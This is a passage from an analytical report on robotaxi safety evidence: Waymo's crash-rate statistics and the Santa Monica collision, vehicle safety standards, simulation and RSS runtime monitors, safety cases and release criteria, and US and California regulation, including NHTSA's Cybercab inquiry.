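If this probability is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so statisticians take the value at which it equals 5% as the 95% upper limit for p. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 3.0, and therefore

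p = 3/n

The rule of three, which limited what could be concluded from Waymo's 7,000 crossings of dark signals, also applies to deaths per mile. A common benchmark for human drivers is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a company needs to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, just short of that, and at 4 million miles a week it has probably driven about 360 million by now. But one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo wasn't to blame, but crash rates include all crashes regardless of fault. The company doesn't publish fatal crashes separately, but includes them among crashes with serious injury or worse. It had three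 of those by June, so probably no more than three were fatal.

| Fatal crashes | Upper limit after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

The benchmark of 1.09 is a little unfair to Waymo because it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the freeways. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over 271.3 million miles. They would have three or fewer by chance about 15% of the time, and one or none about 2% of the time. Waymo's record suggests a lower death rate but doesn't prove one, and the company says it hasn't driven enough to test the difference.

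More miles will narrow the range, but the cars won't have driven them all on the same software. An update can make the driving worse, as the August 2025 release did when it made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, and this would barely change a rate pooled over several years.

### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo estimates whether a person would have done better in a particular crash, which crash rates can't show, by modeling a sober driver who is already watching the hazard. In the Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026, its car hit a child at under 6 mph. The company estimates that the modeled driver would have hit her at 14 mph.

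That estimate is plausible about reaction time, but it assumes the human would have approached at 17 mph, as the car did. The table varies the human's speed and assumes that both brake at 7 m/s², after a delay of 0.5 seconds for the car and 0.8 seconds for the person. These assumptions place the girl about 7.4 m away when she came into view.

| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
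| Waymo's car, as it happened | 17 mph | About 6 mph |
| Waymo's car, slightly slower | 15 mph | Stops in time |
| Attentive human | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | 9 mph |
| Attentive human | 13 mph | Stops in time |

On these figures, Waymo's car would have avoided the girl at any speed below about 16 mph. Assuming different reaction times barely changes that result, as long as the human remains 0.3 seconds slower. A careful person driving at 13 mph would also have avoided her, despite reacting more slowly.

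NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during drop-off. Many parents would slow to a crawl there, but many other drivers would not. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. The table supports his comparison for a driver doing 25 mph. Waymo's car was probably safer than a typical driver would have been here, but less safe than a cautious one.

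It is less clear whether the car stayed within the speed limit throughout. The NTSB gives the limit as 25 mph, but Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably exceeded a 15 mph school limit moments earlier. The Santa Monica Daily Press places the collision about 40 feet past a boundary, perhaps where the lower limit ended. The car had just turned left from a stop sign, so it may still have been accelerating when it crossed that boundary.

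NHTSA is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough, how Waymo intends its cars to drive near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, and what the car did after the impact. That investigation appears to still be open. The NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March and still labelled it preliminary in September.

### Why a low crash rate can hide broken rules

Most traffic violations don't end in a crash, so a fleet can break a rule often without much effect on its crash rate. At 4 million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would have about 140 injury crashes a year. Suppose its cars illegally passed 500 stopped school buses a year, and one pass in 1,000 injured a child. That would add half a crash a year, or less than 0.4%, which is too little to detect in the total.

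The rule still matters, because children cross in front of a school bus expecting traffic to stop. An average can't show that a fleet has become safer at intersections and more dangerous at bus stops. Koopman similarly argues in Infobae that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some of its failures. Its benchmark excludes freeways, so even a collision in a closed freeway lane would not have been counted. The comparison also does not count an ambulance delayed by a stalled car. Austin keeps a public dashboard of such incidents and had recorded 31 by mid-May 2026, including two failures to stop for a school bus. Residents of Dallas had no equivalent dashboard.

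## Standards, scenario tests and safety cases

Crash rates describe software that has already been on the road for months, so a company needs other evidence that a new version is safe enough to release. Engineers get that evidence from standards, simulated scenarios and rules that the car checks as it drives, and they present it in a written argument called a safety case.

Test driving alone can't provide enough evidence. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, assume that society will accept driverless cars only if they kill people a thousand times less often than human drivers, or about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating such a rate would take roughly 30 billion miles, or more than 140 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo drives.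 They add that changing a single line of the planning software would restart the count. The thousandfold target is very strict, but a company with a looser one would also have to start over after such a change.

### Four standards

Four standards cover different parts of the problem. The examples in the table all concern a police officer who has signalled a car to stop.

| Standard | What it covers | Example | Latest edition |
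|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A loose connector blanks the camera that faces the officer | Second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed | The software reads each image afresh and loses the order when a lorry hides the officer | First, June 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | A network misreads an officer in a raincoat because its training images contained few | First, December 2024 |
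| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle without human supervision | The company argues that all these risks together are acceptably low | Third, March 2023 |

ISO 26262 is the oldest of the four. Its current edition, which includes ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers hardware failures and software bugs. Engineers give each hazard an integrity level based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could still avoid the harm. Higher levels have stricter requirements for hardware and software. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with no malfunctions can still crash because of bad logic in its driving decisions. A third edition is due in 2027 at the earliest, according to UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024).

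ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fills part of that gap. It distinguishes an inadequate specification from inadequate performance. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio detected the water and slowed down, apparently as designed, so the specification was at fault. The cars that missed ramp closure signs in Phoenix performed worse than their designers intended. The standard also covers remote assistance that can affect a car's decisions, so a company has to consider what happens when a remote agent gives a wrong answer about a school bus. A second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

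A reviewer can't check a neural network line by line against a requirement to recognise police officers, so the evidence has to come from its training data and tests. UL Solutions explains that ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the two older standards to such systems. It describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety claim. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't cover the details of particular methods, such as the deep neural networks that cars rely on for perception. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publication.

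UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), an American standards organisation, publishes UL 4600 and extended it to self-driving lorries in the third edition (ULSE, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard covers infrastructure and support services if the vehicle's safety depends on them (ULSE, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2022). For Waymo, that would include the remote staff whose slow answers left cars standing in San Francisco. UL 4600 does not cover how well a human driver supervises, so it offers little help with Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

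*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083, another standard for automated driving. ISO 21448 applies up to Level 5, but that does not mean it covers everything that could go wrong with a robotaxi.

None of the four standards sets a maximum crash rate. The goal of the ISO standards is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and the company has to argue which risks are reasonable. Conformance is therefore evidence of careful engineering, but only indirect evidence of how the car drives. ULSE itself describes UL 4600's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. All four apply to vehicles, so humanoid robots need the separate standards discussed earlier.

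### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car waits behind an unloading lorry, as tests predicted | Floodwater on a fast road, after the San Antonio incident |
| Unknown | The car copes with an odd junction that nobody has tested | New software makes cars pass stopped school buses, and nobody has noticed yet |

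Developers reduce known hazards by improving the software or by keeping the car away from them. They have to find unknown hazards through simulation, test driving and reports from the street before they can reduce them.

A software update can move a scenario from one category to another, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with stopped school buses. A company therefore has to repeat old tests on new software, even when the update concerns something else.

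Nobody can count unknown hazards directly, but the pace of discovery gives a rough indication of how many remain. Suppose engineers have recorded N failures and sorted them by kind, and n₁ of the kinds have occurred exactly once. A result known as the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

P(new kind) ≈ n₁/N

If 400 failures have been recorded and 20 kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 5%. This estimate assumes that the cars keep driving in the same conditions, so it no longer applies if the company expands to a snowy city or opens freeway routes.

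### Scenario tests in simulation

A scenario test takes one type of situation, such as a car ahead braking suddenly, and varies details like the speeds, the gap, the road surface and how hard the other driver brakes. Six details with ten values each give a million combinations, most of which are easy to handle.

The dangerous combinations are rare in traffic, so testers simulate them more often than they occur and then correct for it. This technique, called importance sampling, estimates the crash rate per encounter as

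p ≈ (1/N) Σ c_i × f(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here N is the number of runs, and c_i is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. Run i has conditions x_i, which occur in traffic with frequency f(x_i) and which the tester simulates with frequency q(x_i).

Suppose the driver ahead brakes extremely hard once in 100,000 encounters, and the self-driving car crashes in a fifth of those cases and in no others. The true rate is two crashes per million encounters, so 10,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly contain none. If the tester includes extreme braking in half the runs, about 1,000 of the 10,000 end in a crash. The tester then weights each crash by 0.00001/0.5, or 1/50,000, and divides the total by 10,000 runs, which gives an estimate of about two per million.

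The result depends on the assumptions about traffic. If drivers brake that hard ten times as often as assumed, the estimate is ten times too low. The method also can't sample a situation that nobody has built into the simulator. For example, a test of freeway closures with cones and signs would not show how a car responds to police vehicles weaving across an open road.

Simulated streets also differ from real ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator can be accurate for one version of the driving software and wrong for the next. Once in 100 million cases, the new version might do something odd that confuses human drivers but not simulated ones. They conclude that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the driving itself. Their argument is convincing for such rare events but too pessimistic for common ones, which engineers can reproduce on a test track. After the Tempe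 crash, for example, Volvo's simulations of its factory braking system and Thatcham Research's track test gave broadly similar results.

A score from one virtual environment may not carry over even to another. In the paired-instruction tests by You and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 met the looser criteria in 31% of pairs in a driving simulator, but no model exceeded 7% in scenes reconstructed from real roads. The two settings differed in tasks and scenes as well as realism, so the drop doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality.

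A simulator can also match track results in most scenarios and still miss many failures. Suppose engineers run 1,000 scenarios both on a track and in simulation. The car fails 20 on the track, and the simulator correctly predicts all the passes but only ten of the failures. Its results match the track in 99% of scenarios, yet it misses half the failures. A useful validation study would therefore report the share of track failures that the simulator predicted.

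### Runtime monitors and the safe following distance

Any set of tests will miss some hazards, so engineers also use runtime monitors, which are separate programs that check the car's condition or planned movements as it drives. They can slow or stop the car if it breaks a rule. For example, a simple monitor could keep a waiting car from moving while a school bus's stop arm is still out, even if the planner has chosen to go.

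A set of rules that keeps the car within safe speeds and distances is called a safety envelope. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. They turned common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where the view is limited, into formulas. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

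d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, and until then it may accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car may travel before stopping, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

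Take two cars at 15 m/s, or about 34 mph. The rear car responds in 0.5 s, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe gap is

d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 m

If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need a gap of 39.75 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose these values, because more cautious assumptions prevent more crashes but make it harder to drive in normal traffic. At the chosen values, the rear car avoids a crash as long as both cars behave as assumed and the rear car's software detects the car ahead. The next table keeps the 25.7 m gap and changes one condition at a time.

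| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | The rear car stops just in time |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | Collision at about 5 m/s (11 mph) |
| The rear car detects the front car one second late | Collision at about 11 m/s (24 mph) |
| The rear car never detects the front car | Collision at 15 m/s (34 mph) |

The last two rows assume that the rear car holds its speed until it detects the front car. The formula is still correct in both, but the software can't apply it to a car it hasn't detected. A monitor that uses the same object list as the planner can't catch this error. Spare braking capacity helps a little. If the rear car could brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, it would stop in time after the one-second delay, with about a metre to spare.

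*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that cars following RSS avoid collisions when they move forwards and backwards along a lane. It also derived monitors that detect when a simulated car departs from the model. This gives good reason to trust the rules, but the proof can't show that a real car has detected everything around it.

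To deal with missed objects, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger, or reports one that isn't there, with a probability of at most p per hour, the chance of a wrong majority is at most

P(wrong) ≤ 6cp²

where c measures how strongly the errors are linked, and is 1 if they are independent. With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, a wrong majority occurs less than once in a billion hours. Engineers could then test each system for something like 100,000 hours, instead of testing the whole for a billion.

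The reduction in testing depends almost entirely on c. If a tenth of each system's errors have a cause that affects another system too, c is about 10,000 and the limit rises to roughly one error in 170,000 hours. Measuring c is also very hard. If the systems are independent, two of them fail together about once in 10 billion hours, and 100,000 hours of data can't distinguish that from a failure rate a thousand times higher. Using different sensors is still a good idea, but the billion-hour guarantee depends on an assumption that takes about as much testing to verify as the method was meant to avoid.

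RSS also requires the car to allow for people hidden behind obstacles, unless they would have to behave unreasonably to get in its way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a pedestrian behind a parked car won't suddenly cut in, so the car doesn't have to allow for it. The collision in Santa Monica showed that this is a poor assumption outside a school at drop-off time. A regulator could require cars there to allow for a running child, which would force them to drive more slowly.

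### A safety case for a hidden officer

A safety case connects evidence of this kind to a specific claim. In the crash of 8 May 2026, a Waymo car moved off after traffic hid the officer who had stopped it. A safety case for this situation could claim that the car stays stopped for an officer who is briefly hidden. The claim needs numbers to be testable, so the company could, for example, define "briefly" as up to 20 seconds and accept at most one wrong departure per 1,000 such stops.

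The argument is that the car will stay stopped if it does four things correctly.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises the order to stop | Track tests with officers, labelled street recordings | The tests include the uniforms, gestures and light found on the street |
| It keeps the order while the officer is out of view | Runs in which vehicles and pedestrians hide the officer for 1 to 20 seconds | Objects block the sensors in simulation much as they do on the street |
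| No other goal overrides the order | Runs that add a green light, a clear junction or an ambulance behind | Engineers have identified the goals that can conflict |
| Only a new signal or a reliable human answer cancels the order within 20 seconds | Runs with ambiguous gestures and deliberately wrong answers from remote staff | Remote staff can see enough to answer |

By the rule of three, the company needs about 3,000 tests of the complete sequence without a wrong departure to support the claim with 95% confidence. Testing the four parts separately would take more work, because a failure in any of them can release the car, so their failure rates may add up. Each rate would have to stay below one in 4,000, which takes 12,000 clean tests per part. The separate tests are still useful for finding out which part failed. Tests of either kind have to differ in ways that matter, because 3,000 replays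 of the same junction provide little more evidence than one.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that closed-course tests, in which the German testing company TÜV SÜD took part, confirmed that Waymo's cars can recognise officers' instructions. But the car in the May 2026 crash did recognise the officer's signal and stopped. The tests may have been sound without providing any evidence about what happens once the officer is out of view.

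After release, the company should track how often its vehicles wrongly depart from stops involving a hidden officer. If the true rate were one in 1,000, then 2,000 stops would produce two wrong departures on average, and six or more less than 2% of the time, so six would be strong evidence against the claim. The company should also reopen the safety case after a single crash of this kind, because it may reveal a condition that the tests left out.

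To make the count, reviewers would need to search recordings for officers at junctions, including the moments before and after each officer disappeared from view. The software's own record of police orders can't be used because it would omit the worst failures. A car that has lost track of an order will log its departure as normal.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo has published more than most of its competitors about how it approves new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at the company (2025), describes 12 criteria for that approval.

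| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a reference driver when another road user causes a conflict |
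| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and the rate of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how fast new ones turn up |
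| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring after release, with the option to suspend service |

The specialist responsible for each method writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board, which decides whether to approve the release. The board can also approve it with limits on where the cars drive, how many miles they cover and how quickly the fleet gets the software. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) presents the process as a possible model for the industry, which has no agreed way to decide when a car is ready.

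The criteria cover most of the failures described in this report. Waymo published them in May 2025, three months before the release that made its cars pass stopped school buses and also before hundreds of cars stalled in the San Francisco power cut. They already included traffic rules, improper stops and delays to other vehicles, so the weakness was probably in the tests, the targets or the judgement of the results, not in a missing category. Outsiders can't tell which, because the paper gives no targets. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators first need to agree on how to measure the remaining risk.

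The collision avoidance criterion shows why targets matter. Waymo compares its software with a reference driver, such as its model of a sober person who is already watching the hazard. It grades scenarios in groups, so better results in some can offset worse results in others. If the software did better than the reference in 20 of 100 scenarios and worse in five, the group would have a positive balance. Those five would matter far more if they were collisions with a child than if they were near misses with a parked car. The separate criteria for severe injuries and vulnerable road users may catch collisions with a child, but that also depends on unpublished targets.

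Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo can't yet combine all these risks into a single number, so the final judgement is partly qualitative. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. This approach is reasonable, since adding up cyberattacks, traffic jams and injuries would require arbitrary weights. But the decision then depends heavily on the people making it, who all work for the company that wants to release the software.

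A gradual rollout partly protects against mistakes in that judgement. A fault that appears once per 100,000 miles has a 95% chance of appearing within 300,000 miles, which is about half a day's driving for Waymo's whole fleet. But somebody has to recognise it as a fault, and a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may look normal in its logs unless engineers have written a check for that behaviour.

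### Outside audits

Waymo uses internal and external reviewers to check this process. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who develop and run the safety methods, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies. They concluded that the programme met ISO 15026-2, a standard for structuring safety cases, and the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. The announcement doesn't mention UL 4600.

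TÜV SÜD also spent several days observing Waymo's remote assistance operation and found that its policies and practices followed another AVSC best practice. About two months after the announcement, an agent in Michigan wrongly told a car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. One wrong answer among many doesn't show that the audit was careless, but an audit of training and procedures can't establish how often agents are wrong or whether the car should act on a single answer. Testing agents on a few thousand recorded scenes with known answers would help estimate their error rate.

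These audits are better than internal review alone, because an outsider has less reason to overlook a weak process. But their scope is narrow. An auditor who checks how staff choose and document evidence may never test the claims in a safety case, so a well-organised one can still contain a false claim. Waymo's announcement also lists no weaknesses, so readers can't judge how demanding the audits were.

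### Koopman's objections and Waymo's replies

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman calls the school bus violations "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument". Waymo's process let the fault reach the road and then approved fixes that didn't end the violations. He adds that the company drove most of its miles on earlier software, so those miles are weak evidence of the current version's safety. By his standard, a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation.

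He also argues that Waymo's cars break the school bus law far more often than people do. By his count, Austin ISD recorded 24 violations for a local fleet of about 200 Waymo cars, or 12%, compared with roughly 1% for human drivers. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because robotaxis drive much more. In late 2025, each Waymo car averaged about 650 miles a week. If a private car covers 220, the gap shrinks from twelvefold to about fourfold. This adjustment still doesn't account for how often each group encounters school buses.

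*A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (Koopman, June 2026) extended the criticism to floods and freeway closures. In all three cases, Waymo kept operating after a quick fix, and more incidents followed. Koopman asked why anyone should expect the next fix to work. Waymo cars entered closed lanes eleven more times that autumn, after the June software update, which made his question harder to dismiss.

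Waymo usually answers the school bus criticism by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries. Favarò and colleagues had already offered a better reply in 2025, arguing that a company needs to consider both average results and behaviour in single events to judge safety. This is close to Koopman's position, since a release with an excellent crash rate could still fail for breaking an important rule. The remaining disagreement is whether Waymo enforces that principle.

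*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which Koopman wrote with the legal scholar William Widen, explains why a lower total risk isn't enough. One concern is risk transfer. Suppose a fleet cuts injuries in a city from 100 to 60 a year, but injuries to children near school buses rise from one to five. Most people would object if the company ignored the rise in injuries to children because the total had fallen. Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident, and accepts that a strict utilitarian might not.

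Evidence from IIHS and from Waymo itself still supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do, so "collapse" is too strong a word for its whole argument. The violations do refute the narrower claim that the cars reliably obey school bus signals. They also weaken every claim that depends on Waymo's ability to find regressions and verify fixes, and Koopman has the better case on that point.

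He proposed removing stopped school buses from the operational design domain until Waymo could show that its cars handled them. He suggested avoiding bus routes at school times or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, and pointed out that Austin ISD has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo declined to suspend service during those hours. For closed freeway lanes, Waymo has since largely followed his recommendation by keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

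## Who permits driverless vehicles, and on what proof

Waymo's Safety Board approves each software release, but governments decide whether the cars may be on the road. Governments differ most in whether they require proof before a car is deployed or act after a defect appears.

| Regime | Who approves | Evidence before deployment | Reports afterwards | Who can stop a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
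| US federal | Nobody, because the manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | Compliance with vehicle standards, none of which tests driving software | Certain crashes, safety defects | NHTSA, through a recall |
| California | The DMV, and the utilities commission for paid rides | Test miles and a safety case | Crashes, mileage, immobilised cars, police notices | The DMV, immediately if there is an imminent hazard |
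| UN draft regulation | A national approval authority | Safety case, audit and tests | Performance and incidents in service | The authority that gave approval |
| United Kingdom | The transport secretary | Proof that the car drives safely and legally by itself | Information set by regulations | The transport secretary |
| China's pilot scheme | The industry ministry, with other authorities | Tests and a safety assessment | Incidents and operating data | The same authorities |

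### Self-certification in the United States

Each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the agency checks afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, but not whether software can recognise a pedestrian. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals therefore needs no special federal approval.

States control permits and traffic law. Some require testing and permits, while others prohibit vehicles from operating without a driver, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026).

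### The Cybercab

NHTSA opened an audit query on 3 September 2026 into how Tesla had certified about 1,000 Cybercabs. The car, which has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, entered service the same day. Tesla says the cars meet all applicable standards, and NHTSA wants to know how far that claim depends on Tesla having decided that some standards don't apply.

The brake standard is the hardest for Tesla to avoid, because under it "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. Among other things, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had attached temporary controls to certify the car. Removing them before delivery might break the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit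 Demand* (2026), which puts the maximum penalty at $139 million.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), Tesla replied, but the public version contains only one sentence, claiming that the whole file is confidential. Three months after the launch, outsiders still don't know Tesla's legal argument.

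Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose vehicle also lacks human controls, applied for an exemption from eight standards in August 2025. NHTSA granted it on 29 July 2026, after concluding that the vehicle was as safe as one that met the standards. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. It must publish maps of where they operate and report problems such as improper stops, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. Such a cap would defeat Tesla's plan to build millions of Cybercabs, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

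Tesla has a reasonable case that the brake rule is out of date. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a passenger could press a pedal by accident and interfere with the software. In June 2026 NHTSA itself proposed dropping hand and foot brake controls for vehicles that humans will never drive, but the proposal doesn't change the law. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thinks the Cybercab doesn't comply under any reasonable reading of the rule, according to International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*.

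The dispute also shows a deeper limit of self-certification. Even if Tesla added a pedal and mirrors to the Cybercab, the federal government would still not have checked whether it brakes for a child.

NHTSA plans to fill that gap with tests of "behavioral competencies", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that manufacturers can be certain whether their vehicles pass. He hopes to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends. The agency has withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme under which it would have reviewed companies' safety evidence.

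### Bills in Congress

Two bills would bring safety cases or national standards into federal law, but neither appears to have passed.

The BUILD America 250 Act would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for driverless lorries and other commercial vehicles. Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that a vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. A person would have to be on board when the vehicle carried mainly children. A House committee advanced the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. Despite its headline, Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) makes clear that the full House had not voted.

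The SELF DRIVE Act also covers cars and would require federal safety standards by September 2027. A House panel advanced it in February by a much narrower majority, 12 to 11, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. The draft that FreightWaves describes would override state restrictions on self-driving vehicles, replace NHTSA's Standing General Order with a national data repository, and stop states from demanding crash reports that the repository already covers. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

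### California's 2026 rules

California would lose the most from such an override. On 28 April 2026 it adopted rules that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the most comprehensive in the country. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for a deployment permit. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy lorry. To charge for rides, the company also needs approval from the state's utilities commission.

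The California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require an applicant to describe its safety case and its evidence in five areas: functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The first three correspond to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The DMV may consult outside experts, and it approves the application if the applicant's evidence convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules set no maximum crash rate.

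By the rule of three, 50,000 test miles without a crash would exclude only rates above 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate of 4.06 that IIHS researchers found. So nearly all the proof for a car has to come from the safety case.

A company must apply again to add a new area or type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, or remove a restriction, such as one on driving in bad weather. Ordinary software updates aren't on that list, so the August 2025 release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses would probably not have needed new approval under these rules.

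After deployment, companies must give the DMV their full federal crash reports, even if NHTSA stops requiring them. They also report mileage and immobilised vehicles every quarter.

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue the company a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The section that creates the notice sets no fine, so enforcement depends on the DMV's power over permits. The notices should still help to record violations that officers see but that don't end in a crash.

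Two other requirements address what went wrong in the San Francisco power cut. Staff who know the vehicle's situation must now answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can declare an exclusion zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The two-minute limit applies only to giving that instruction, so a car stuck in a crowd may still be unable to leave.

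Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's trade association, said these rules gave companies "a clear, workable path to test and deploy" (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*).

### The legal basis of the freeway ban

The DMV can now restrict a permit without suspending it. It can limit a fleet's size, hours, area or types of road, or require a test driver in each car. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard.

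California's DMV used that phrase when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after they repeatedly entered closed lanes. The order covered Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*.

The wording matches two provisions of the deployment rules. Section 228.22(c) allows an immediate reduction in a company's operational design domain, including the road types it covers, but refers to a hazard from "testing". Section 228.24(b)(9) allows immediate restrictions when *deployment* poses an imminent hazard, so it is probably the firmer basis for stopping commercial trips. The testing permit falls under separate rules.

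Waymo had five days to request a hearing, and the DMV would have had to hold it within 21 days of the request. Requesting a hearing would not have suspended the ban. The DMV must lift the ban once it is satisfied, based on Waymo's data, that the company has corrected the problem.

The DMV could arguably go further, because its rules also allow it to immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's freeway recall, filed eight days after the ban, still has no permanent remedy. Leaving the cars on surface streets is a more proportionate response, because the recall concerns freeway closures. In 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit altogether.

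### The UN, the United Kingdom and China

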